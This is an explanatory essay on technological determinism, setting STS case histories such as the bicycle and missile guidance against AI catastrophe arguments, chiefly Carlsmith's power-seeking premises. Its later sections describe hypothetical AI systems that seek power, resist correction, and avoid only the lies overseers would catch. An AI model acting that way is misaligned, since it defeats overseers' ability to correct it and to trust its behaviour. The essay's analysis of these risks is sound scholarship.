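# Technological Determinism in the Dispute Between Science and Technology Studies and AI Risk Scholarship

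## What is technological determinism, and who is arguing about it?

Technological determinism is a family of views about technology's role in history. People who hold these views stress that technological change follows its own course, that technology has great power to shape society, or both. Few scholars apply the label to themselves. Mostly critics use it, and their targets now include researchers who warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

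One side of the dispute says that advanced AI is coming and asks how humanity can survive it. The critics reply that "is coming" hides the decisions of identifiable people: the executives who order the next model, the investors who pay for it, and the officials who permit the data centre. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes that estimate and objects to the way of speaking it reflects. According to the essay, virtually every influential American who talks about AI presents it as at some level out of control, so that people can only put up guardrails and nobody proposes to design the motor. Citing Amodei is awkward for either side, since he is one of the people whose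 decisions the phrase "is coming" leaves out.

### The fields involved

Science and technology studies (STS) is the academic field that studies how people and institutions make, use and govern science and technology. In *Contemporary Approaches for the Study of Technology and Society*, Shaw Garlock counts the idea that social forces shape technology among the field's major contributions. One approach within STS, the social construction of technology (SCOT), explains a design's success by the social groups that gave it meaning and settled disputes over it. STS scholars have built their case on histories of particular technologies, such as bicycles and missiles, and they usually conclude that the outcome was contingent, meaning it would have been different had people chosen or acted differently. They differ in how far they take this view. Shaw Garlock reports that Madeleine Akrich rejected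 both simple determinism and strong constructivism, the latter because it treats people as the only actors and ignores how inflexible objects can be.

AI risk scholarship is research on how advanced AI could cause catastrophe, including human extinction or lasting loss of control. Researchers in the field reason from capability forecasts, the incentives of competing developers, and scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to the computation, data or parameters used in training. Some describe a sudden disaster and others a gradual one. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds determinism even in the gradual scenarios, arguing that they borrow only superficially from sociology, economics and history and understate how institutions, interests and meanings help shape the path technology takes.

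AI safety is the research community that works to prevent harm from advanced AI, especially catastrophic harm. Some of its members try to train models to behave as intended, some test models for dangerous abilities, and some work on regulation. Much of the motivation for this work comes from risk scholarship, and the same person often does both, but an engineer can work on AI safety without having a view about what drives history.

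AI ethics is the research community that works on bias, injustice, accountability and power in AI systems, mostly those already in use. STS vocabulary is easy to find in its work. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) makes the rejection of determinism central to a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a technology together with the society around it. The paper applies the same objection to ethics, arguing that adopting ethical principles does not by itself produce ethical technology. *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026), addressed to researchers in information retrieval (the field behind search engines), criticises colleagues who accept an AI future as inevitable and try only to moderate or delay its harms. A dispute over determinism may explain why STS influenced AI ethics and not AI safety, but that hypothesis needs separate evidence.

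### Two claims under one name

The word "determinism" covers two claims. The autonomy claim is that technology develops by its own logic, largely regardless of what people want. The shaping claim is that technology determines how society changes. Definitions often combine the two. The political theorist Langdon Winner, quoted by Shaw Garlock, described determinism as the idea that innovation is the basic cause of social change and that people can do little except watch. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, emphasizes shaping, giving the example of someone who credits the spread of literacy mainly to the printing press.

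A person can hold either claim without the other. Someone who accepts only the shaping claim might think that governments and manufacturers chose the car over the tram, and could have chosen otherwise, but that once the roads were built, the car determined where people lived and shopped. Someone who accepts only the autonomy claim might think that engineers were bound to invent the car sooner or later, but that town planners remained free to keep it out of the centre.

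Each claim also has a hard version, which leaves almost no room for choice, and a soft version, which leaves some. Paragas and Lin, in *Organizing and reframing technological determinism*, go further and place technological determinism on a continuum with social determinism, the view that society decides what becomes of technology. Joyce, Umney and colleagues (2023), in *New social relations of digital technology and the future of work*, call hard determinism unusual in studies of labour and industrial relations, but find traces of determinism there in habits such as overstating how new a system is. In their example of the New York taxi trade, researchers credit "algorithmic control" with weakening drivers who work through apps. Yet compulsory satellite tracking had already given the city trip data that put licensed drivers at a disadvantage in pay talks, with no algorithm involved.

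### Bimber's three readings and Wyatt's four kinds

In a 1990 article on whether Karl Marx was a technological determinist, the political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three things writers had meant by the term.

- On the normative reading, a society lets efficiency and productivity stand in for ethical and political judgement, and technology then seems to run by itself.
- On the nomological reading (from the Greek for "law"), the laws of nature and the present state of technology allow only one future, whatever people believe or want.
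- On the unintended-consequences reading, technology has effects that nobody foresaw or chose, and so escapes control in part.

Bimber thought that only the nomological reading should be called technological determinism. If technology escapes control because people prize efficiency too highly, as the normative reading holds, then the cause is their norms, which they could change. An unintended consequence shows the limits of foresight, not that the technology made the result inevitable. The same applies to AI. A developer who skips a safety test to save a month fits the normative reading, and a model that picks up an ability its makers never planned is an unintended consequence, but neither case is evidence that only one future was possible.

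Sally Wyatt, an STS scholar, looked instead at how people use the idea. In her chapter *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008), she asks why determinism persists after scholars have discredited it, and distinguishes four kinds. The AI sentences in the table are illustrations.

| Kind | What the speaker does | An AI sentence of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Justificatory | Defends a decision by pointing to the march of technology | "AI is transforming our sector, so we have no choice but to cut 400 jobs." |
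| Descriptive | States as fact that technology develops apart from social forces and causes social change | "AI improves by its own technical logic, and societies change in response." |
| Methodological | Starts the analysis from the technology and works outwards to society | "To picture 2035, first work out what AI systems will be able to do by then." |
| Normative | Holds that technology has slipped out of reach of political accountability | "AI is now too big and too complex for any legislature to steer." |

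These sentences call for different answers. The justificatory one may be insincere. *Technological determinism and discursive closure in organizational mergers* (2004) reports that leaders of high-tech organisations publicly justified managerial decisions by invoking the "inevitability" of technology, which spared them from taking responsibility for those decisions. The University of Sussex's *Sussex academics challenge tech‑driven futures in a UNESCO think‑piece* raises a similar suspicion on a larger scale, that power over technology is concentrated among interests that find it convenient for technology to appear deterministic. That may well be true, but a convenient belief can also be correct, so the motive does not settle the descriptive question.

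The methodological sentence commits its speaker to the least. It only picks a starting point for analysis, so a forecaster can use it while believing that governments could halt the whole enterprise. The danger is that whatever the analysis considers second gets less attention. This is part of the criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, which extends the word "determinism" to scenario-writing that privileges technical momentum. The normative sentence matters politically because few legislatures will try to steer AI if enough voters think that none can. Dotson (2015) treats the belief that certain technologies are unavoidable as a political problem in its own right, and looks for the everyday experiences that lead citizens to hold it.

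### Heilbroner's fixed sequence

The economist Robert Heilbroner wrote the classic scholarly defence of a qualified determinism, *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He took up Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. It led him to ask whether technology develops in a fixed order, and whether a given technology imposes a given kind of society.

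He argued that technologies develop in a fixed order, along "one and only one grand avenue of advance". The steam-mill follows the hand-mill, the hydroelectric plant follows the steam-mill, and nuclear power follows electricity. He gave three pieces of evidence. First, separate inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that they are working along a common frontier. Second, technology seems to make no sudden leaps. Nobody experimented with electricity in 1500, for example, or tried to extract power from the atom in 1700. Third, he suggested that many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what technology could do in twenty-five or even fifty years, though without timetables and with room for surprises.

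He thought two constraints explain the pattern. An age can build only what its knowledge allows and its industry can make. Hero of Alexandria built a steam engine in antiquity, as an expensive toy. James Watt and Matthew Boulton wanted one that would produce power economically, so they needed large iron cylinders accurate enough for a piston to fit. Making those cylinders required a metal-working industry, which in turn depended on a division of labour and a slow accumulation of capital.

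Heilbroner said that this made the idea plausible enough to investigate, not that it proved it. That seems about right, and the weakest part of his evidence is the willingness of scientists to make predictions. The constraints do support an order of prerequisites, since a steam-mill can't be built without the metalwork, but they don't imply that a society with the metalwork will get the steam-mill. *technological inevitability* (2008), a blog post about this kind of inference, cites the water mill in the ancient world and the Betamax video recorder as technologies that never came to full development. Heilbroner had limited his own claim about the sequence to societies interested in productive technology, and he said that social incentives influenced where technology advanced. Interchangeable parts failed to take root in France and England, for lack of government interest or market demand,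 and succeeded in America with government support.

He was even more cautious about society. He argued that a technology needs a certain workforce and chain of command. Craftsmen of the hand-mill era could work at home and vary their hours, while the steam-mill required operatives to be at the factory on a strict schedule. He left politics open because the Soviet Union had a technical base much like that of old-fashioned capitalism. He expected the computer to bring the technician and the bureaucrat, but could not say whether they would serve a capitalist or a commissar. He called this position "soft determinism", a phrase he borrowed from William James. Marx's line is doubtful even as history. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie cites work by the historian Marc Bloch suggesting that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills because central water mills made it easier to exact dues.

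Heilbroner treated determinism itself as a product of history. He concluded that technology looks like an autonomous force in a period when markets and science have unleashed technical change but the agencies that might guide it are still rudimentary. Far greater public control, he thought, would end the problem. Many STS scholars could accept this view. Smith (1994) reprinted Heilbroner's article in *Does Technology Drive History?*, a collection of thirteen essays on the question. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has since proposed that determinism also arises from military and economic competition, which pushes societies onto set paths.

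### Prediction, likelihood and fatalism

Heilbroner treated predictability as a sign of a fixed sequence, but people can predict choices too. Anyone can predict that most shops in a small town will close on Christmas Day, even though the shopkeepers are free to open. The atomic bomb is another example. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, which told President Roosevelt that a nuclear chain reaction was almost certainly achievable in the immediate future and could lead to extremely powerful bombs. The forecast was good, but the bomb also required Roosevelt's decision and, as Technology and Society recounts, massive resources from him and Congress. Germany, whose research had prompted the alarm, never mounted a sustained effort. Physicists could predict what was physically possible, but physics couldn't tell them which government would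 pay for it.

Likelihood is a separate matter again. Suppose that a town council will approve a bridge with 95% probability, because nearly all its members want one. The bridge is very likely and wholly contingent, since a "no" vote would stop it. Now suppose that somebody has rolled a die and put a cup over it. The chance of a six is one in six, and nothing anyone does will change the number under the cup. So a figure such as Amodei's 25% does not reveal, taken alone, how open the future is. For that one needs to compare two probabilities. If C is the catastrophe and a and b are two courses of action, C depends on the choice to the extent that

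P(C | people do a) ≠ P(C | people do b).

An overall figure of 25% could mean 25% on either course, or 50% on one and zero on the other if the two courses are equally likely. A government would need very different advice in each case.

Fatalism is the belief that an outcome will happen whatever anyone does. A determinist need not be a fatalist, because human effort can be among the causes. Jacques Ellul, a French theorist of technology with a reputation for pessimism, rejected the charge of fatalism. Shaw Garlock quotes a passage in which Ellul says that man is determined but can overcome necessity, and that doing so is freedom. People who warn of an AI catastrophe in the hope of preventing it are not fatalists about it either.

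They may still hold the autonomy claim. In October 2025 the US senator Bernie Sanders released a video lecture on AI and the working class, in which he said he feared that perhaps 100 million American jobs would be lost within ten years. Technology and Society reads him as describing a force that acts on people and that nobody controls. Yet Sanders insisted that the harm was avoidable, and proposed a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and higher taxes on the wealthy to fund health care. Those remedies would begin once the technology had arrived. *Position* (2025), a call for AI research built around real applications, describes how such a view treats the communities that AI affects as eventual adopters, with no part in deciding what researchers develop.

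## Why did science and technology studies reject determinism?

STS scholars rejected determinism mostly because of case histories. When they studied the years before a machine took its familiar form, they found rival designs, disputes about what the machine was for, and winners that many engineers had not expected. They also objected on political grounds, because citizens who think nobody can steer technology will not try. But a belief can discourage people and still be true, so the factual argument against determinism depends on the case histories.

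### The bicycle

In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) used the best-known case, the bicycle, to set out the approach now known as the social construction of technology (SCOT). They borrowed their method from the sociology of science, where David Bloor had argued that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. Belief in X-rays, which exist, therefore needs a social explanation as much as belief in N-rays, which don't. Applied to machines, this means a historian can't say that the modern bicycle won because it was better, but has to find out how people came to see it as better.

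Pinch and Bijker argue that the bicycle's development looks like a straight line only in hindsight. The usual history runs from the boneshaker, through the penny-farthing, to the low-wheeled "safety" bicycle. In the 1880s, however, people saw several very different machines as serious rivals to the penny-farthing (then called the Ordinary), and manufacturers sold some of them. Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879, a low machine with a chain drive, is important in the usual history, but it failed commercially.

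They first identify the relevant social groups, meaning sets of people who share an understanding of what the machine is. Young men "of means and nerve" rode the Ordinary for sport. Women were expected to keep to tricycles, and in 1885 a magazine told a young lady that riding a bicycle was not in itself sinful and might be excusable if she had no other way to reach church on a Sunday. Anti-cyclists threw stones at riders and pushed sticks into their wheels. On this approach, something counts as a problem with a design only if it is a problem for some group.

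Next comes interpretive flexibility, the idea that one machine can mean different things to different groups and that these meanings lead to different designs. The Ordinary's pedals turned the front wheel directly, so its speed was

v = ωr,

where ω is the rate at which the rider turns the pedals and r is the radius of the wheel. At one turn a second, the 56-inch wheel of the Rudge Ordinary of 1892 gives about 16 km/h, and a 30-inch wheel would give less than 9. Riders who wanted speed therefore wanted bigger wheels. Women and older men saw a machine that threw its rider over the handlebars when it hit a stone, and designers who had them in mind lowered the front wheel and moved the saddle back. Pinch and Bijker conclude that there were really two high-wheelers, a "macho machine" and an "unsafe machine", each with its own line of descendants. This is a stronger claim than that people find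 different uses for the same object, because here the disagreement changed the object.

People also disagreed about the air tyre. John Dunlop and his supporters offered it as a cure for vibration, which was worse on small wheels. Sporting cyclists on high wheels didn't accept that vibration was a problem. Most engineers disliked the tyre, and one reviewer predicted that it would slip on muddy roads and be hard to keep inflated. The public thought it looked ridiculous. Other makers dealt with vibration with springs in the frame and saddle, and spring frames were still sold in 1896.

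The last step is closure, when a group stops treating the matter as a problem. Pinch and Bijker call it rhetorical closure when a seller simply announces that the problem has gone. The makers of the Facile, a somewhat lower version of the high-wheeler, advertised "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew that its height and the rider's forward position were dangerous. The air tyre was accepted through what Pinch and Bijker call redefinition of the problem. When racers first tried it on the track, spectators laughed until it outpaced every rival, and before long no serious racer would ride without air tyres. Sporting cyclists and the public had accepted the tyre as a way to go fast, although Dunlop had set out to solve a different problem. By 1898 people took it for granted that a safety bicycle had low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond frame and air tyres. Pinch and Bijker therefore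 treat the invention of the safety bicycle as a nineteen-year process rather than an event of 1884.

The race is hard for a social explanation to account for, because no group decided that the air tyre would be faster. Pinch and Bijker answer that speed need not be the most important thing about a bicycle, and that racing on a track differs from riding on a road. That is fair, but it only shows that people chose the test, and the tyre's physical properties still decided who won. The chain drive mattered in a similar way, since with the right gearing a 30-inch wheel covers as much ground per turn of the pedals as a 60-inch wheel without it. Pinch and Bijker also leave out how the engineers came to accept the air tyre, calling it "another story", though the engineers are the group most likely to have been persuaded by technical performance. The cycling historian Nick Clayton later disputed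 parts of the history. The claim that survives is fairly modest, namely that people's concerns decided which problems designers worked on and which tests counted, within limits that no group could set for itself.

### Missile accuracy

A determinist could accept all this and say that tyres and frames are details, but that performance follows a set path as machines get faster, smaller or more precise. MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* examines such a case, the guidance of long-range nuclear missiles.

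An inertially guided missile calculates its position without radio signals or star sightings. Gyroscopes track its direction, accelerometers measure each change in speed, and a computer adds up the changes. If an intercontinental missile's speed is off by one foot per second when its engines cut out, it lands roughly a mile from its target. Between about 1960 and the mid-1980s, American designers reduced the typical miss from a mile or more to around a hundred metres, an improvement that looks inevitable on a graph.

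MacKenzie argues that increasing missile accuracy was not a natural or inevitable result of technological change. Designers expected, and promised, that each system would be more accurate than the last. The US Air Force wrote this expectation into its requirements and paid for the work, partly because an accurate warhead could destroy a Soviet missile in its silo. The money sustained specialist laboratories, above all the one Charles Stark Draper had founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and their next success confirmed the expectation. In his essay collection *Knowing Machines* (1996), MacKenzie compares this kind of pattern to a self-fulfilling prophecy, which lasts in part because the people involved believe it will. According to a review in *Books and Culture*, he also found standard economic explanations unpersuasive because they rest on the empirically faulty assumption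 that firms maximise profit.

The best evidence comes from customers who faced the same physics as the Air Force but cared less about accuracy. Airlines also used inertial navigation, but once it could bring an aircraft close enough to its destination, they cared more about reliability and cost, and accuracy stopped improving much. The US Navy intended its first Polaris missiles for retaliation against cities, so it asked for less accuracy than the Air Force later did. The bicycle case has no comparison this good, because it can't show what happens to a line of improvement when buyers stop asking for it.

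Still, expectation and money are not enough to make a technology succeed. Physicists have expected fusion power for decades, and governments have funded the research, but there is still no working power station. Gyroscopes kept improving partly because it was physically possible to improve them. The buyers were also two rival superpowers, so it is unclear whether either could have stopped safely.

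MacKenzie also treated the accuracy figures as open to dispute. The United States tested its missiles by firing them from California to Kwajalein in the Pacific, but in a war they would have flown over the Arctic, and critics doubted that results from one route would hold for the other. Arguments like this were disputed in the "science wars" of the 1990s, when scientific realists and social critics of science fought over how facts come to be. Chaudhury (2019), in *Donald MacKenzie's Inventing Accuracy and the Science Wars*, recalls the book as rich material for those debates. MacKenzie's point about technological trajectories doesn't depend on which side was right, because someone who believes every published accuracy figure can still think that the Air Force could have bought something else.

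### Hughes and technological momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied electric power networks, took a position between the constructivists and the determinists. He argued that large technical systems acquire momentum, a resistance to change that comes from investment, skills, standards and interests.

One of his early examples was the German chemical company BASF. Before the First World War it learned to make ammonia by combining nitrogen and hydrogen at high pressure. After the war it had expensive plant and a large staff who knew high-pressure chemistry, and it looked for other uses for them. It made methanol, and then petrol from coal. The synthetic petrol cost more than petrol from oil, and in 1933 IG Farben, the combine that BASF had joined, reached an agreement with the new Nazi government, which guaranteed it a market. The firm had a commitment that was expensive to abandon,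 and the government was willing to pay for it, but the chemistry didn't force anybody to make the agreement.

Hughes developed the idea in an essay for *Does Technology Drive History?*, the collection that reprinted Heilbroner's article. He argued that society has most influence over a system while it is young, and that a large, mature system shapes society more than society shapes it. So the constructivists are mostly right about a young technology such as the bicycle in 1880, while soft determinism is closer to the truth about a mature system such as an electricity grid in 1980.

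Momentum differs from the autonomy claim because the investments and skills that sustain it belong to people, who can lose them or give them up. The oil shock of 1973, for example, helped push American car makers away from the large cars they had organised their factories around. But on Hughes's view, constructivists also can't assume that a system is easy to rebuild just because people built it. The main weakness of the concept is that historians usually apply it afterwards. If they say a system had momentum because it kept going, and lost it because it stopped, they have explained nothing. To do better, they would have to measure the capital, staff and contracts first and then predict how hard the system will be to change.

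### The political argument

Citizens, like engineers, have expectations about technology, and Dotson argues that citizens' expectations help keep the public out of decisions. He calls determinism a "governing mentality", a tacit and often ill-considered set of assumptions that shapes how people deal with one another politically. If most citizens believe that technology advances by its own logic and that people ought to build whatever they can, then the government's only job is to prepare everyone for the next stage. People rarely consider refusing a technology or asking for a different version of it. The technology then arrives without opposition and changes how people live, which seems to confirm the original belief, in what Dotson describes as a vicious circle.

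Dotson's main example is American farming. Citing a 2014 study by Hamilton, he says that powerful people in the mid-twentieth century used the word "agribusiness" to make centralised, industrial farming seem inevitable. He thinks this helped shift farm policy towards corporate subsidies, and says that advocates of local and less chemical farming are still fighting its effects.

He sees a newer version in "permissionless innovation", a phrase he traces to Vinton Cerf of Google. Adam Thierer of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, defines it as allowing experiments with new technologies by default, unless somebody makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm, and dealing with problems later. Its supporters are not determinists in the usual sense, since they partly accept that nobody knows what a technology will do. But the public still ends up adapting to what others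 have already built, much as it does under determinism.

Hess (2015), in *Power, Ideology, and Technological Determinism*, shares Dotson's aim but thinks beliefs explain too little by themselves, and that people with money and influence spread them. Permissionless innovation, in his account, is part of a broader free-market ideology that large corporations and conservative donors promoted through think tanks, public relations firms and media outlets. Candidates for office in the United States must also win over wealthy donors before they face voters. A town where nobody has ever believed in determinism can still lose to a fossil-fuel company. Hess therefore puts more hope in coalitions with enough power to fight back, which might include small businesses, trade unions or technology firms.

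Hess seems right about this, and Dotson says that belief is only one of several barriers. Neither estimates how much it matters. In the agribusiness case, talk of inevitability accompanied a change of policy, but farm companies had reasons to want that policy whatever anyone believed. A better test would compare places where companies had similar interests but voters had different beliefs.

### Objections from people who study technology

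Some of the sharpest criticism of social constructivism came from scholars who also wanted more democratic control of technology. In *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993), Langdon Winner complained that constructivists explain in detail how a technology came about but show little interest in what it does to people. He also thought they overlooked power, because a researcher who follows the groups that took part in a dispute will miss excluded groups and objections that never reached the agenda. Finally, he argued that if every view of a machine is just one more interpretation, scholars have no basis for calling the machine good or bad.

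The method itself gives some support to the charge that it misses groups. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* advises researchers to find the relevant groups by looking for people who mention the artefact in the same way. This works for women cyclists and even for stone-throwing villagers, because they left traces in magazines and memoirs, but it works badly for people whom nobody asked about the artefact. King Leopold's agents in the Congo used forced labour to meet the demand for rubber that the air tyre helped create in the 1890s, but those labourers are not among the groups in the bicycle story.

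In 1984, Pinch and Bijker planned a further stage of research that would connect a design to its wider social and political setting, but they could only suggest how it might work. Klein and Kleinman, in *The Social Construction of Technology*, later tried to fill this gap with ideas from organisational sociology and political economy, so that researchers could study how social structures influence what gets built.

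Winner's complaint about consequences matters more for the dispute over determinism. The bicycle and missile histories are evidence against the autonomy claim, but they offer very little evidence about the shaping claim because they stop once the design has settled. Brey (2005) notes that scholars of technology generally agree that significant changes in behaviour, status and institutions often accompany a new technology. Yet constructivists tend to reduce the supposed properties of an artefact to what social groups do and think, which makes it hard for them to say that the artefact contributed anything. Hess notes that Winner had warned in 1977 against throwing out the baby with the "methodological bath water". On Hess's account, scholarly determinists go wrong when they give a single cause for social change and when they treat technology as coming from outside society. A historian can avoid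 both mistakes and still study how cars changed cities.

Some also complain that STS scholars spent decades attacking a straw man. Dotson doubts that anyone outside the popular media holds the nomological view, on which only one future is possible. Heilbroner heavily qualified his position. Ellul and Winner, whom critics often call determinists, blamed societies for letting efficiency and profit displace other values. Yet a standard history of the field still describes social constructivism as having finally defeated determinism.

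For *On Technological Determinism* (2015), Allan Dafoe searched Google Scholar for "technological determinism" and reviewed how scholars used the term in the 20 highest-ranked results from each of three leading journals: *Science, Technology & Human Values*, *Social Studies of Science*, and *Technology and Culture*. He describes it as mainly a critic's term, which scholars use to dismiss certain kinds of claim. These 60 references can't show how common that use is across the field, because a search ranking is not a random sample. Even a hostile literature would not show that the critics were wrong. A similar search for "astrology" in astronomy journals would probably find plenty of justified hostility. To show that determinism became a straw man, one has to compare what the critics said with what Heilbroner or Ellul wrote, as Dotson does.

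### Designs and capabilities

The case histories show that some designs were contingent, but it doesn't follow that the capabilities, meaning what those designs allowed people to do, were contingent too.

Imagine that only two designs could have given people a fast bicycle, a high-wheeler H and a low-wheeler L, and that one of them was bound to win. If racers dominate the market (call this a), the high-wheeler wins with probability 0.8. If cautious riders dominate it (b), the low-wheeler wins with probability 0.8. Which design wins depends heavily on which group has more influence. But the probability of getting a fast bicycle of some kind is

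P(H | a) + P(L | a) = 0.8 + 0.2 = 1,

P(H | b) + P(L | b) = 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.

The total is the same in both cases, so the capability doesn't depend on the choice. We can therefore infer almost nothing about whether a capability is contingent from the fact that a design is. The reverse inference works, because the total can differ between a and b only if the probability of at least one design differs too.

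MacKenzie's case goes further than the bicycle because missile accuracy is a capability. It shows that how accurate an organisation's missiles became, and how soon, depended on what it was willing to pay for, but not that precise weapons were avoidable in the long run. A military later paid for satellite navigation, which offered another way to guide weapons accurately. When rich organisations badly want something they can reach by several routes, closing one route may only delay them. MacKenzie went on to ask whether societies could uninvent nuclear weapons themselves, which is a much larger question than whether they could have built less accurate missiles.

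Selection also biases the evidence on both sides. Researchers who use SCOT look for controversies, where competing interpretations show up. Technologies that met no serious rival give them little to study, so we can't infer from their cases how often technology could have gone another way. Heilbroner's evidence has the opposite bias. He pointed to discoveries that several people made at about the same time, but a discovery that nobody made leaves no such record. Much of the evidence on both sides is compatible, since several inventors can arrive at the same capability by different designs.

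A history of rival model designs would therefore not show that a dangerous AI capability is avoidable. Evidence like that from the airlines would help more, because it shows what happened to one kind of performance when buyers no longer wanted to pay for it.

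## Which steps in the case for AI catastrophe are determinist?

People who warn of an AI catastrophe usually argue in four steps that advanced AI is feasible, that someone will build it, that it will be hard to make safe, and that a failure would be catastrophic. A critic who calls the whole argument determinist treats four different claims as one. The autonomy claim appears mainly in the second step, and the shaping claim in the fourth.

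Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, splits the argument into six premises. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they model the world well enough to work out how gaining or keeping power would affect those plans. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Each percentage below is his credence in a premise, assuming the earlier ones are true.

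| Premise, by 2070 | Credence | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | Weak autonomy claim, about the pace of research |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Neither, unless one adds that people will act on the incentives |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Neither (engineering) |
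| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways nobody intended and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Partly autonomy, since someone has to deploy them |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Shaping |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss in the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | Neither (a value judgement) |

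### Feasibility and the completion conjecture

A constructivist can accept that physics permits a machine to plan better than a person, since that is a claim about nature. Adding a date makes it a claim about history, because the date depends on how many people work on the problem and who pays them. Carlsmith writes that humans will probably be in a position to create such agents "if we so choose", barring catastrophe, deliberate choice or some other disruption of science. His 65% estimate is therefore partly a forecast that research will continue.

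He admits that the evidence behind the figure is loose. He drew on a model that extrapolates scaling trends and on surveys of experts. In 2017, experts gave a median chance of more than 30% or more than 50%, depending on the question's wording, that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066. For the "full automation of labor" by the same year, they gave 3% or 10%.

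The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed a much more general claim, the technological completion conjecture. Under this conjecture, unless scientific and technological development efforts effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. *Technological completion conjecture*, a wiki entry on the effective altruist discussion site EA Forum, has used both this wording and a broader one, in which people eventually obtain every capability that the laws of physics allow. The narrower wording is easier to defend because physics allows many things that nobody would bother to build.

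This is an autonomy claim about capabilities, so it is compatible with everything Pinch and Bijker found about bicycles. It is very hard to test because it has no dates. For example, airlines stopped paying for more accurate navigation, but a defender can always answer that somebody will want it later.

The condition also leaves less room for choice than it seems. Suppose that research in general continues forever, but every government permanently refuses one important capability. The conjecture would then be false, so anyone who believes it must think that no such refusal can last. Since nothing in physics supports that belief, it must rest on a view about people, roughly that given enough time someone will want the capability and be able to get it.

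Other writers drop the condition. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) distinguish "strong transformationalists", who think that AI will inevitably transform society, from "weak" ones, who think it likely. Their strong transformationalists include the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge; the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who calls the merger of human and machine intelligence our "destiny"; and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. They count Bostrom as weak because he makes the outcome depend on whether current trends continue and whether superintelligence is feasible.

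Fisher and Severini suspect that the difference is smaller than it looks. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) took its dates from expert surveys, and they think believers in inevitability had probably influenced the experts. Only 31% of those invited to one survey replied, and about 68% of its respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. This is a fair reason to distrust the dates, but a badly estimated probability doesn't turn a conditional claim into a determinist one.

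### Will someone build it?

Carlsmith's second premise is easy to misread because he uses "incentives" in an unusually broad sense. He says that if people buy tables, and flammable wood is the cheapest material for making them, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would be just as happy with fireproof ones. Similarly, developers might build planning systems because planning is useful, or because training a general planner is the cheapest way to automate many tasks at once. Planning might also emerge unintentionally in a system they trained for something else.

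He puts most weight on usefulness. His 20% doubt comes mainly from the possibility that planning isn't very useful and that collections of specialised systems could do the same work. Very little of it comes from the possibility that people will see the advantage and decline it. He wrote this in April 2021, when he thought it unclear whether systems like GPT-3 planned at all.

So the claim that "someone will build it" enters with the fourth premise, which is about systems that somebody has deployed. The second premise is about incentives, and people sometimes don't act even on strong ones. Carlsmith defends the claim by pointing to the number of actors and how much they differ in caution. He expects the less responsible ones to use APS systems despite the danger, and the others to feel pressure to follow.

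Towards the end of the report, Carlsmith says outright that he has been assuming "some of us" will "barrel ahead anyway". *Shorter version of report on existential risk* again says that "some of us" are pouring resources into building something like a second advanced species. This wording is better than saying that AI "is coming", because it attributes the building to people. But it still takes their decision to build for granted, which makes it a soft version of the autonomy claim.

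Summaries of the argument can leave out the decision to build the systems. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises with its own claims, while noting that they are not identical. Carlsmith's first premise is that building the systems will become possible, whereas the review's precondition is that the relevant systems "will be developed in the not-too-distant future".

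The best support for expecting someone to build is what one might call convergent incentives, meaning that many developers want the same technology. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that when several actors could each take some step alone, the chance that one of them will take it approaches certainty as their number grows. If each of n developers independently goes ahead with probability p, then

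P(at least one builds) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose that each developer is 90% likely to refuse, so that p, its probability of building the technology, is 0.1. If the developers decide independently, the chance that at least one builds it is 88% with twenty developers and 27% with three. The technology forces nobody to build it, but with twenty developers the outcome looks close to inevitable. The 88% no longer applies if the work is so expensive that only three organisations can afford it, or if a treaty means that developers no longer decide independently. This calculation leaves out how rivalry changes each developer's p.

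### Two kinds of convergence

Convergent incentives are easy to confuse with instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek the same means. Money, computing power and not being switched off help with almost any goal. Carlsmith relies on this idea in his fourth premise. He thinks a capable planner with faulty objectives, whatever they were, would have reason to gain power and resist correction.

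Instrumental convergence is a claim about how planners behave once they exist. It could be true even if every government banned them and nobody ever built one. The claim that developers will compete to build advanced AI is separate, and could be true whether or not that AI would seek power. Only this second claim is about technological history, so only it can be determinist in the sense that STS scholars object to.

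The two claims are easy to confuse because the reasoning behind them is similar. Rival firms and states also have different goals, and may all want advanced AI because it would help them achieve those goals, which one could call a human case of instrumental convergence. But the two claims need different evidence. Evidence that trained systems rarely resist correction does not show whether companies will build them, nor does historical evidence that governments can stop companies show how the systems would behave.

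### Safety and catastrophe

The third premise is not determinist, whether or not it is true, because it is an engineering claim about how AI systems respond to training. Carlsmith worries that developers select systems by how they behave in training, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' objectives. If developers penalise a system for lying, for instance, they may get one that avoids only the lies they would catch.

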